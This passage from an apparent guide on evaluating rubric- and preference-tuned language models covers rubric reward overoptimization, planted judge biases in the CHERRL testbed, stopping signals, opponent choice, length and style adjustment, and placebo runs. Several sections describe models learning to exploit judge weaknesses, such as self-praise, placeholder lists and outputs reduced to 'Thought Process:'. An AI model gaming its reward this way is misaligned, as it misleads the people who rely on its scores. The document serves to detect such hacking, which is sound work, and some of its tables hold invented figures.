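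Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that rubrics cause such losses because they mostly reward additions. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from their medical rubrics, and 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format. Only 8.6% went to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria met by the model being trained rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

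This explanation is plausible, but Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for it is correlational. They compared checkpoints of the same run, and any two quantities that increase during training will be correlated. To establish the cause, someone would have to change the rubric and train again.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes an experiment of this kind, although it changes how it combines the criteria, but not their wording. Under the usual weighted sum, a response can miss the most important point and make up the lost marks on several easy ones. The table shows scores for a four-billion-parameter model after training with different versions of the reward.

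| Reward | Criteria like those in training | Withheld criteria |
|---|---|---|
| none (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| same criteria, in groups that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| same criteria, one overall score for the list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

In medicine, both alternatives to the weighted sum used the same criteria and recovered about a third of the loss or slightly more. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none of it. The weighted sum is therefore part of the cause, and length alone is not. But the best of these models still scored 17 points below the untrained model, so most of the loss remained. In science, alternatives that kept the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost.

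An evaluator can check for this weakness before training by editing some of the starting model's answers and rescoring them. In 300 medical cases, naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, so the penalty for the deletion was no larger than the noise. A developer who sees similar results should fix the rubric before using it as a reward.

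### Plotting both scores over training

Comparing only the starting and final models can miss damage that happened late in training. A model that improved for 200 steps and then got worse for 400 may still finish ahead of where it started, and the evaluator would not learn that an earlier checkpoint was better. Evaluators can catch this by scoring the same held-out prompts at regular checkpoints with both the training judge and a reference judge.

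In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this test every 20 steps. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested it on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult prompts. The reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, which is a good reason to use it only for testing.

The reference judge's score and the training judge's score both rose at first. The reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 points to 44. In a second run, on science, the reference judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak of 67.5%.

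The medical decline is less certain than the scientific one. The medical peak is the highest of about 30 measurements, so it is probably slightly inflated by chance, and the average score over steps 400 to 600 was 28.2%, only three points lower. There was also only one run of each kind. Chance variation in the peak can't account for the 21.5-point scientific decline.

This pattern is older than rubric rewards. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed it for learned reward models in 2023, and it became known as reward-model overoptimization. Yang, Guo and colleagues summarise the finding as a reference score that rises, peaks and then decays as optimisation continues. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review, adds that the 2023 work covered both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of several responses. The problem persists with rubrics,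 even though they make rewards more explicit.

The developer can also use the plot to choose a checkpoint, picking step 240 based on the reference judge's score instead of the late checkpoint they would have picked using the training judge's. The prompts used to make this choice count as a development set, so the final result should come from new prompts and preferably another reference judge.

Yang, Guo and colleagues also propose a remedy called rubric dropout. At each training step, they leave a random 30–50% of a rubric's criteria out of the reward, so satisfying any one criterion doesn't raise the reward every time. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, and tests still use the full rubric. With about half of the criteria dropped, the average reference score late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The peak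 scores hardly changed, and the science score still fell by 16.4 points, so dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it.

The method works better when near-duplicate criteria are dropped together, since otherwise the ones that remain keep rewarding the same behaviour. Overlap is also a problem when criteria are withheld from training. If training rewarded "advises seeing a doctor" and the evaluator withheld "recommends medical attention", a good score on the withheld criterion is no evidence that the model learned anything beyond the rubric.

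### A stopping signal from the model's own probabilities

Reference judges are expensive to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge but does need access to the model's probabilities. The model first writes responses with the rubric in its prompt. The evaluator then computes how probable the model finds each of these responses with and without the rubric:

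gap = average of [ log-probability per token, prompt only − log-probability per token, prompt and rubric ]

The gap is normally negative because the responses are more probable when the model can see the rubric. Suppose the average is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it at the start, and −0.7 and −0.6 later. The gap shrinks from −0.3 to −0.1, which means the model has come closer to writing without the rubric what it would write with it.

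In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely during training, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing in the middle of training, at about the time the panel's score peaked, while the training judge's score did not show when to stop. For three sizes of medical model with the weak judge, stopping at the training judge's peak would have lost only 1.81% of the best panel score at most, compared with at most 0.13% when using the gap to decide when to stop. The difference would be larger in a run that collapses like the science run in *Rubric Dropout*.

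The gap measures closeness to what the rubric asks for, so it can't reveal a bad rubric. In medicine, with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the starting model.

In the same experiment, putting the rubric in the untrained medical model's prompt raised its panel score from 0.25 to 0.75, a much larger gain than training with the weak judge produced, which never took the model above 0.38. Much of the score on such a rubric depends on whether a response includes the listed items, and the starting model could already supply most of them when told what they were.

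### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which of a judge's biases the model will exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this observable with a testbed called CHERRL, which adds a bias of the experimenter's choice to the reward:

training reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × (1 if the response has the planted feature, otherwise 0)

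The planted features were particular words, a particular format, blessing phrases and self-praise. Wang, Hao and colleagues tried each one with Qwen3-4B on two tasks, instruction following and HealthBench. The model learned to exploit the feature in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were blessing phrases in instruction following and the format in HealthBench, so a bias in a judge doesn't prove that a tuned model has exploited it.

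The table shows when exploitation began in the other six runs. The odds ratio compares how often good and poor responses had the feature during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means good responses had it more often.

| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
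| Instruction following | particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The model took longer to learn features that initially correlated with poor answers. Six runs is a small sample, but a 400-step trial would have shown no problem with self-praise, and the developer might then have trusted the judge in a longer run.

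The damage also showed up outside CHERRL's own scores, on IFBench, where a program checks whether the model followed instructions. Ordinary training raised the model's score from 31.7 to 33.3, while the three instruction-following models that exploited a planted bias scored between 23.7 and 27.3. This matters because CHERRL's ordinary score also comes from a language model, which has biases of its own.

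Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of exploitation. It has access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted bonus. The better of its two versions was off by 20 steps on average over the six runs, although it was 82 steps late in the run with the planted format. An evaluator could use a tool like this to decide which checkpoints to regrade first.

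### When diverging curves mislead

Yang, Guo and colleagues correctly argue that a constant bias in a judge would shift its whole curve up or down, and so could not make one curve fall while the other rises. But a changing gap between the curves isn't necessarily evidence of hacking, because real judges have error rates rather than a constant bias. Suppose a training judge always credits 95% of the criteria that a response meets and 40% of those it doesn't (invented figures). If the model improves from meeting 20% of its criteria to meeting 50%, the judge's score rises from 51% to 67.5%. The gap between the judge's score and the true score shrinks from 31 points to 17.5, though the judge's error rates haven't changed. The direction of the curves is better evidence, because the judge's score has to move in the same direction as the true score as long as the judge credits met criteria more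 often than unmet ones, at rates that are the same for every criterion and checkpoint.

Yang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that error rates that change during training are harder to rule out. Both the training judge's and the reference judge's errors can change. For example, if a model's true quality rises from 50 to 60 but it starts putting every answer into bullet points, a reference judge that deducts 15 points for bullet points will lower its score from 50 to 45. If the training judge's score climbs at the same time, the plot will look like hacking even though the model has improved.

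The responses in *Rubric Dropout* are evidence against this reading. Late in training, they were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science response reached the length limit. When the two judges disagreed, the training judge had nearly always credited something that the reference judge rejected.

An evaluator can test the reference judge directly by having people mark criteria on responses from an early and a late checkpoint, without knowing which is which. If the reference judge agrees with people on 85% of 200 early verdicts and 75% of 200 late ones, all from different prompts, the difference is about 2.5 standard errors. The judge is then less reliable on the later responses, and the evaluator can't trust its curve without further checking.

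Reference judges can also miss the same errors as the training judge. All the scores then rise together, and regrading doesn't reveal the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues say they can't exclude this. Each member of their panel agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of criteria. Against the marks of medical and scientific experts, the members had macro-F1 scores (an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to passes and fails) of only 79 to 81. The strong training judge scored 80, so the panel was no better by this measure. The agreement and F1 figures come from different responses and aren't directly comparable, and experts also disagree among themselves, but high agreement within a panel still doesn't prove that it is accurate.

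If the reference judges don't find the gain when they regrade the answers, the evaluator has good reason to doubt it. If they do find it, that is weaker evidence that the gain is real, because they may all be making the same mistake, such as believing a false figure in a confident answer. The correctness check therefore has to cover as many of the regraded prompts as possible.

### What is known for DPO

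All the experiments on rubric rewards in this section used reinforcement learning, mostly GRPO, so the model could discover the judge's mistakes by trial and error and keep whatever was rewarded. DPO trains on recorded pairs, so one might expect it to exploit those mistakes less.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern of overoptimization in DPO, sometimes before the first pass through the data ended. The model can still overfit to accidental features of the labelled pairs.

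*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) examines the problem in summarization, reporting win rates under a reference reward model for several strengths of β, the setting that keeps a model close to its starting point. With weak regularization, a modified form of DPO stayed closer to the starting model and avoided overoptimization. *RePO* (2025), which describes a related training method, reports a similar pattern with GPT-4 as the reference judge. Win rates rose and then fell as training concentrated on fewer pairs.

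An evaluator can run the same tests on a DPO model with small changes. If a judge model labelled the training pairs, it can mark the saved responses as the training judge. If people labelled them, there may be no training judge to rerun, but the evaluator can still plot the reference judge's win rate against the distance from the starting model:

distance = average of log( p(response) / p₀(response) ), over responses that the tuned model writes

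Here p and p₀ are again the probabilities under the tuned and starting models. If the win rate falls as the distance grows across checkpoints or values of β, the extra training is probably harmful. None of these DPO studies measures an exploitation rate or compares judging with and without a rubric, so figures such as the rise from 39% to 65% apply only to the reinforcement-learning runs that produced them.

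## Testing whether the gain belongs to the opponent, the length or the format

A win rate depends on both models being compared. The base model in the Thinking Machines tutorial kept generating text after finishing its answer. Almost any model that stops in time would beat it, so a high win rate against it is weak evidence of a model's quality. Even if several judges agree, the evaluator needs to know how much of the tuned model's lead comes from a weak opponent and how much from answers that are longer or more neatly formatted.

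### How the opponent affects a ranking

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, used each of 22 models in turn as the single opponent, or anchor, for all the others. The 750 prompts came from Arena-Hard-v2.0, a set of difficult user requests and creative-writing tasks. Five language models acted as judges. To get a reference ranking from each judge, the researchers also compared every model with every other, which took over 850,000 comparisons in total.

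Very strong and very weak opponents produced the worst rankings. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B as the opponent, the ranking ordered about 5 of the 231 model pairs differently from the reference ranking. That number was about 21 with o3, the strongest model, as the opponent, and about 20 with Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest.

On roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model. If two models both lose to o3 on a prompt, the result doesn't show which is better. In general, if a share x of the models beats the opponent on a prompt, two models picked at random get different results with probability about 2x(1 − x). This is 50% when half the models beat the opponent, but only 18% when a tenth do.

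Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if their verdicts against the opponent differ. Only 45% of samples were informative with o3 as the opponent, compared with 61% for the best choice, o3 Mini. This affects how many prompts an evaluator needs. For a one-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate p, the number of informative comparisons is

n = ( 1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p)) )² / (p − 0.5)²

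For a win rate of 55%, n is 617. Dividing by 45%, the share of prompts that can separate two models, gives the 1,372 prompts that Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate for o3, nearly twice as many as the benchmark has. That figure is too low if the judge records only wins, losses and ties, because the 45% counts a slight loss and a clear loss as different verdicts. Without that distinction, at most a third of the prompts could separate two models, which raises the total to at least 1,850.

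They also conclude that the opponent matters as much as the judge. The correlation with human rankings differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst opponents, depending on the judge, and by 0.18 between the best and worst judges. The comparison is a little unfair because the gap between best and worst tends to be wider among 22 opponents than among five judges. Still, the opponent deserves more thought than evaluators usually give it.

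Testing whether tuning improved one model is a different task from ranking 22 models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise using a natural baseline where one exists, and comparing all pairs when there are no more than three models. For a tuned model, the natural baseline is the model it was tuned from. When the two are compared directly, every verdict other than a tie is informative, so about 617 non-tied verdicts from independent prompts would be enough to detect a 55% win rate.

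### Four opponents for a tuned model

If the tuned model beats the starting model head to head, tuning has changed the responses in a way the judge prefers. The same gain might be possible without tuning, so the evaluator should add three more opponents. The win rates below are invented.

| Opponent | Tuned model's win rate | What a result near 50% suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80% | Tuning made no difference that this judge rewards. |
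| Starting model, prompted to follow the rubric | 52% | An instruction achieves about as much as tuning. |
| Starting model, best of four samples | 50% | Choosing among samples achieves about as much as tuning. |
| Unrelated model of similar strength | 58% (starting model: 26%) | The tuned model and the unrelated model are about equally good. |

The prompted opponent receives the rubric's general requirements as an instruction, such as "ask for a specific remedy and give a date for a reply". The instruction shouldn't include the criteria for individual prompts, because these can reveal what a good answer should contain. That is one reason putting the rubric in the prompt helped the starting model so much in the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues. The evaluator should write the instruction carefully, using development prompts, because a careless one makes the opponent easier to beat.

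An instruction can also make the starting model worse. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, used DPO to tune a model that reads images and text, with training data built from concise answers. On their own benchmark, the tuned model scored 61.01. The starting model scored 8.65 points lower when it was prompted to be concise, but only 1.53 points lower without that prompt. Readers can easily misread a report that gives only one of these differences, because the larger is relevant to developers who need concise answers and the smaller to those who don't.

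The best-of-four opponent is the response a judge picks from four written by the starting model. If a judge is consistent and never declares a tie, the best of n responses beats one more response from the same model with probability n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to be the best. For n = 4 that is 80%, which matches the tuned model's win rate in the table without any tuning. If the tuned model wins only about half the time against this opponent, tuning may mainly have made the starting model's better responses more frequent. Users would still benefit, because they would no longer need to generate four responses to get a good one. The training judge should pick the response, because tuning had access to the same signal, and a reference judge should then make the comparison.

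The unrelated model guards against a win that depends on one fault of the starting model, such as continuing to write after giving the answer. The starting and tuned models are each compared with it on the same prompts, and the gain is the tuned model's win rate minus the starting model's. The unrelated model should be close to both in strength, for the same reason that o3 was a poor opponent. A small trial can identify unsuitable candidates. In tests by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, estimates of informativeness from ten prompts and at least three models had a correlation above 0.86 with the informativeness measured on the full set.

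Randomness in the responses adds noise to all these comparisons. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) suggest running both models with the same random seed, so that they pick the same next word wherever they assign the same probabilities. On benchmarks with known answers, sharing a seed required up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. They expect it to help when models are similar enough, as fine-tuned versions of one model may be. In pairwise comparisons, however, it can change the win rates, even with unlimited samples. The evaluator should therefore use one method for all the opponents and report which one.

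### Checking the win rates against each other

The first two results in the table imply a third. The Bradley–Terry formula, used earlier for the scores of single responses, can also be applied to whole models by giving each a strength s:

P(A beats B) = e^(s_A) / ( e^(s_A) + e^(s_B) )

The odds that A beats B are then e^(s_A − s_B), so the odds for two pairs among three models determine the odds for the third pair. The tuned model beats the starting model 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1. It beats the prompted model 52% of the time, or odds of about 1.08 to 1. The prompted model should therefore beat the starting model with odds of 4/1.08, or about 3.7 to 1, which is a win rate of about 79%.

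The evaluator should run this comparison on the same saved responses. If the result is close to 79%, the three win rates are consistent, and the evaluator can conclude that the instruction accounts for nearly all of the gain for this judge. With 400 independent verdicts per pair, the difference between the predicted and observed rates has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so an observed 75% would be consistent with the prediction but 65% would not. Because the same prompts appear in all three comparisons, resampling whole prompt families gives a more accurate standard error.

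A result of 65% could mean that the judge's preferences are non-transitive, so that it prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A. Suppose a judge compares three complaint letters by counting the qualities on which each one is better:

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | A | B | C |
| Remedy requested | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Letter A beats B on tone and brevity, B beats C on tone and remedy, and C beats A on remedy and brevity. The judge is consistent on each quality, but no letter is best overall. Fixed rubric totals can't produce this cycle, because if A's total is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's must be higher than C's.

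*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that combining several coherent orderings may explain many apparent inconsistencies in model preferences. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats cycles mainly as a sign of unreliable judgments worth filtering out, but notes that trade-offs between qualities can make some of them genuine. Repeating the judgments can help an evaluator tell genuine cycles from noise, since cycles caused by noise will often disappear while those caused by trade-offs should persist.

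Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often cycles occur on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, cycles occurred on 4.0% of prompts when the three models differed clearly in strength and 8.5% when they were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21–23%, close to the 25% expected if a coin toss decided each of the three comparisons. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports cycles with later judges too, at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

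Position bias causes some of these cycles. In Xu, Ruis and colleagues' experiments, judging each pair in both orders reduced the stronger judge's non-transitivity by 17–44% compared with assigning the order at random. Letting the judge declare ties made both position bias and cycles more common, which is another reason to judge each pair in both orders.

The cycles mostly averaged out over the whole benchmark. Among 20 models, Xu, Ruis and colleagues found no case where A beat B overall, B beat C and C beat A. The win rates were still slightly inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo drew with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should have beaten Claude 3 Opus at the same rate, but it won 72% of the time. Small discrepancies like this were enough to change the rankings, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank whichever model served as the opponent.

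Such a mismatch can also appear without cycles. Suppose the tuned model beats the starting model 80% of the time on every kind of prompt, but beats the prompted model 90% of the time on half of the prompts and 14% on the other half. Its average against the prompted model is 52%. Applied to each half separately, the formula predicts that the prompted model beats the starting model 31% of the time on one half and 96% on the other. These average 63%, instead of the 79% the formula gives from the overall win rates. The judge's preferences are transitive on every prompt, but tuning and prompting help with different prompts, which the developer would want to know.

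A failed check is therefore a reason to compare the win rates by family type before attributing the failure to the judge. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) offers a formal test for larger sets of models. It similarly notes that a poor fit shows that the comparisons have a cyclic component, but the overall preferences may still be transitive.

### Adjusting for length

The tuned model can beat any of the four opponents merely by writing longer answers. Rubric rewards in particular tend to lengthen responses, as the previous section showed. A model can also win by writing shorter answers. Thinking Machines' *Learning from Preferences*, a page of example training recipes, includes one that trains a model to generate shorter responses. If the judge in that exercise picks the shorter of two responses, a 99% win rate means that the model has learned to be brief, and a model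 that replied "Yes" to every prompt would do just as well.

The simplest check is to compare the models on prompts where their responses are about the same length. The table below groups the 400 invented prompts from the four-cell table by the length of the tuned model's response relative to the starting model's. The tuned model won 266 of the 400 comparisons.

| Tuned model's response | Prompts | Wins | Win rate |
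|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20% longer | 280 | 210 | 75.0% |
| Within 20% | 80 | 42 | 52.5% |
| More than 20% shorter | 40 | 14 | 35.0% |
| Total | 400 | 266 | 66.5% |

On the matched subset, the lead almost disappears. But with 80 prompts, the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 63%, so a moderate lead remains possible. The subset may also be unusual. For example, it may contain mostly simple questions that both models answer briefly. Tuning also affects which responses match in length, so the subset has the same flaw as comparing only correct answers.

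A regression uses all the prompts. In its simplest form, it models the log-odds of a win as

log( P(win) / (1 − P(win)) ) = a + b × d

where d is the difference in length. Setting d to zero gives the predicted win rate for responses of equal length, 1/(1 + e^(−a)). Taking d as 1, 0 and −1 for the three rows, the best fit has a ≈ 0.18 and b ≈ 0.90. The adjusted win rate is about 55%, with an interval from 48% to 61%. This is narrower than the interval from the matched subset, but it depends on the assumption that length has the same effect on the log-odds at every step.

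Length-controlled AlpacaEval (Dubois et al., 2024) made this kind of adjustment popular. The original benchmark ranked models by their win rate against one fixed model, and long answers did well on it. The newer version fits a regression with terms for the models, the difference in length between their answers and the difficulty of the instruction, then predicts each win rate with the length term set to zero. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models' responses, later added a "style control" that adjusts for both length and formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text.

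Xu, Ruis and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's rankings with Chatbot Arena's. Length control raised the correlation from 81.4% to 95.0%. Replacing the single opponent with a full tournament raised it by only 4.0 points without length control and 1.4 points with it. Length therefore seems to have distorted AlpacaEval's rankings more than the choice of opponent. However, the Arena ranking they used had been adjusted for style, so some of the improved agreement came from making similar adjustments to both rankings.

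### When length is worth having

These adjustments can remove a real gain. For example, the tuned model's letters may be longer because they now state the amount owed and a date for a reply, which makes them better. The coefficient b measures only how wins vary with length, so it can't show whether the judge rewards padding or content that takes more words.

In Yu and colleagues' experiment, a prompt asking for concise answers reduced the starting model's average score from 59.48 to 52.36 and its score on knowledge questions from 71.94 to 61.02. The reasoning score also fell by almost nine points, possibly because the model left out working that helped it reach the right answer. One prompt on one model is limited evidence, and the prompt may have changed more than the length, but the lower scores indicate that this model's extra words were not all padding.

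It is best to report both the raw and the adjusted win rates. In the example, the tuned model wins 66.5% of comparisons when responses are judged as users would see them, and about 55% after adjustment for length. The evaluator can then check what the extra words contain. The raw figure is more relevant if the longer responses include more of the facts on a list drawn up in advance, and no more errors. If they only add introductions and repetition to the same facts, the adjusted figure is more relevant. Readers who pay by the word or read on a phone may prefer a shorter response even when the longer one contains more facts, which is why some rubrics include a length limit.

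### Rewriting both responses into one style

Format is harder to put into a regression because it includes everything from bullet points to a confident opening. In an extreme case from the survey by Gupta and Joshi, phrases that introduce reasoning could fool a judge. After one model was trained against that judge, 94% of its outputs were just "Thought Process:". Most format effects are subtler and occur in answers that have some content.

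A program can remove headings, bold text and bullet points from both responses before the judge sees them. This is easy to do and shows how much of the win rate depends on visible formatting. It leaves tone and phrasing unchanged, so a separate model can then rewrite both responses as plain prose of similar length, without adding, correcting or omitting any claim. If the tuned model's win rate falls from 66.5% to 56% (again invented), about two-thirds of its lead over 50% depended on presentation.

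Real effects can be about this size. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model trained against a reward model for reasoning steps lost 43% of its gain in reward when its responses were rephrased. That reward model was supposed to assess logic, which rephrasing should not have changed.

The rewriting model can change a response's content as well as its format. It may drop a useful qualification, correct a wrong figure or make a vague answer clear, and the weaker response will usually benefit more from the corrections and clarifications. The evaluator can test for this by planting errors in some responses, having the model rewrite them, and counting how many of the errors survive. The correctness check should also give the same results before and after rewriting. A clear structure may really help the reader, so a win rate that falls after rewriting doesn't prove that the gain was false.

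Another useful test is to rewrite the starting model's responses in the tuned model's style, without adding content, and have the judge compare each rewrite with its original. If the rewrites win 63% of these comparisons, style alone can produce most of a 66.5% win rate with this judge.

### Placebo training runs

A placebo run changes the training itself, whereas the checks so far alter the responses or the opponent after training. The developer trains another copy of the starting model on the same prompts, with the same settings and for the same number of steps, but removes the information about quality from the preferences. Any gain the placebo model makes can't have come from that information.

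There are two useful versions. For shuffled labels, the developer tosses a coin for each pair to decide which response counts as the better one. For a length-only preference, the longer response always counts as better. An invented set of results might look like this:

| Training labels | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Real preferences | 66.5% |
| Shuffled | 51% |
| Length only | 63% |

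The shuffled run suggests that training by itself contributed little here. The length-only run suggests that most of the gain could have come from learning to write longer answers. The evaluator should compare the length-only model directly with the model trained on real preferences instead of subtracting 63 from 66.5, since the two may win for different reasons. If the model trained on real preferences wins 60% of the time, it has learned something beyond length that the judge rewards.

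A length-only run can still carry information about quality. If raters preferred the longer response in 65% of the pairs, labelling by length reproduces the real label in 65% of cases. The developer can prevent this by selecting equal numbers of pairs in which raters preferred the longer and the shorter response. Partly shuffled labels also keep some of the signal, so they are not a placebo either. If a share f of right-or-wrong rewards is flipped at random, the remaining signal is 1 − 2f of the original, which is 20% when f is 40%. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B, trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test. It reached 75.9% with correct rewards and learned nothing with half the rewards flipped.

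That last result is what one would expect of a placebo, but uninformative rewards sometimes have a much larger effect. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and assigned the rewards at random in some runs. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. A developer who ran only the true-reward training would have credited those rewards with the whole gain, although random rewards produced one almost three-quarters as large. Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing from such rewards.

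Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some suspect that the Qwen models had already seen similar problems, so almost any further training could bring out what they had memorized. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination, but argues that its own training data doesn't overlap with Qwen's. It examines clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change the model's probabilities, and concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads probability over possible outputs.

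*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) emphasises the starting model and the prompt. In one experiment, an OLMo-2 model was trained with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the instruction "Solve the math problem" came before the string, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The paper suggests that a prompt can elicit useful behaviour by itself, and some random updates happen to reinforce it. Something similar occurs without training. In *TR-ICRL* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B answered more accurately with spurious reward messages in its prompt than with none, though less accurately than with messages based on a majority vote.

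These experiments used rewards for right answers, and their results may not carry over to shuffled preference pairs, especially in DPO. But they show that a placebo result from one model can't be assumed to hold for another, so the placebo run needs the same starting model, prompts and training method as the real run. One placebo run isn't enough if results vary much between runs. Runs of the Thinking Machines tutorial differed by about 15 points, so the order of a single placebo run at 63% and a single real run at 66.5% could easily have been reversed.
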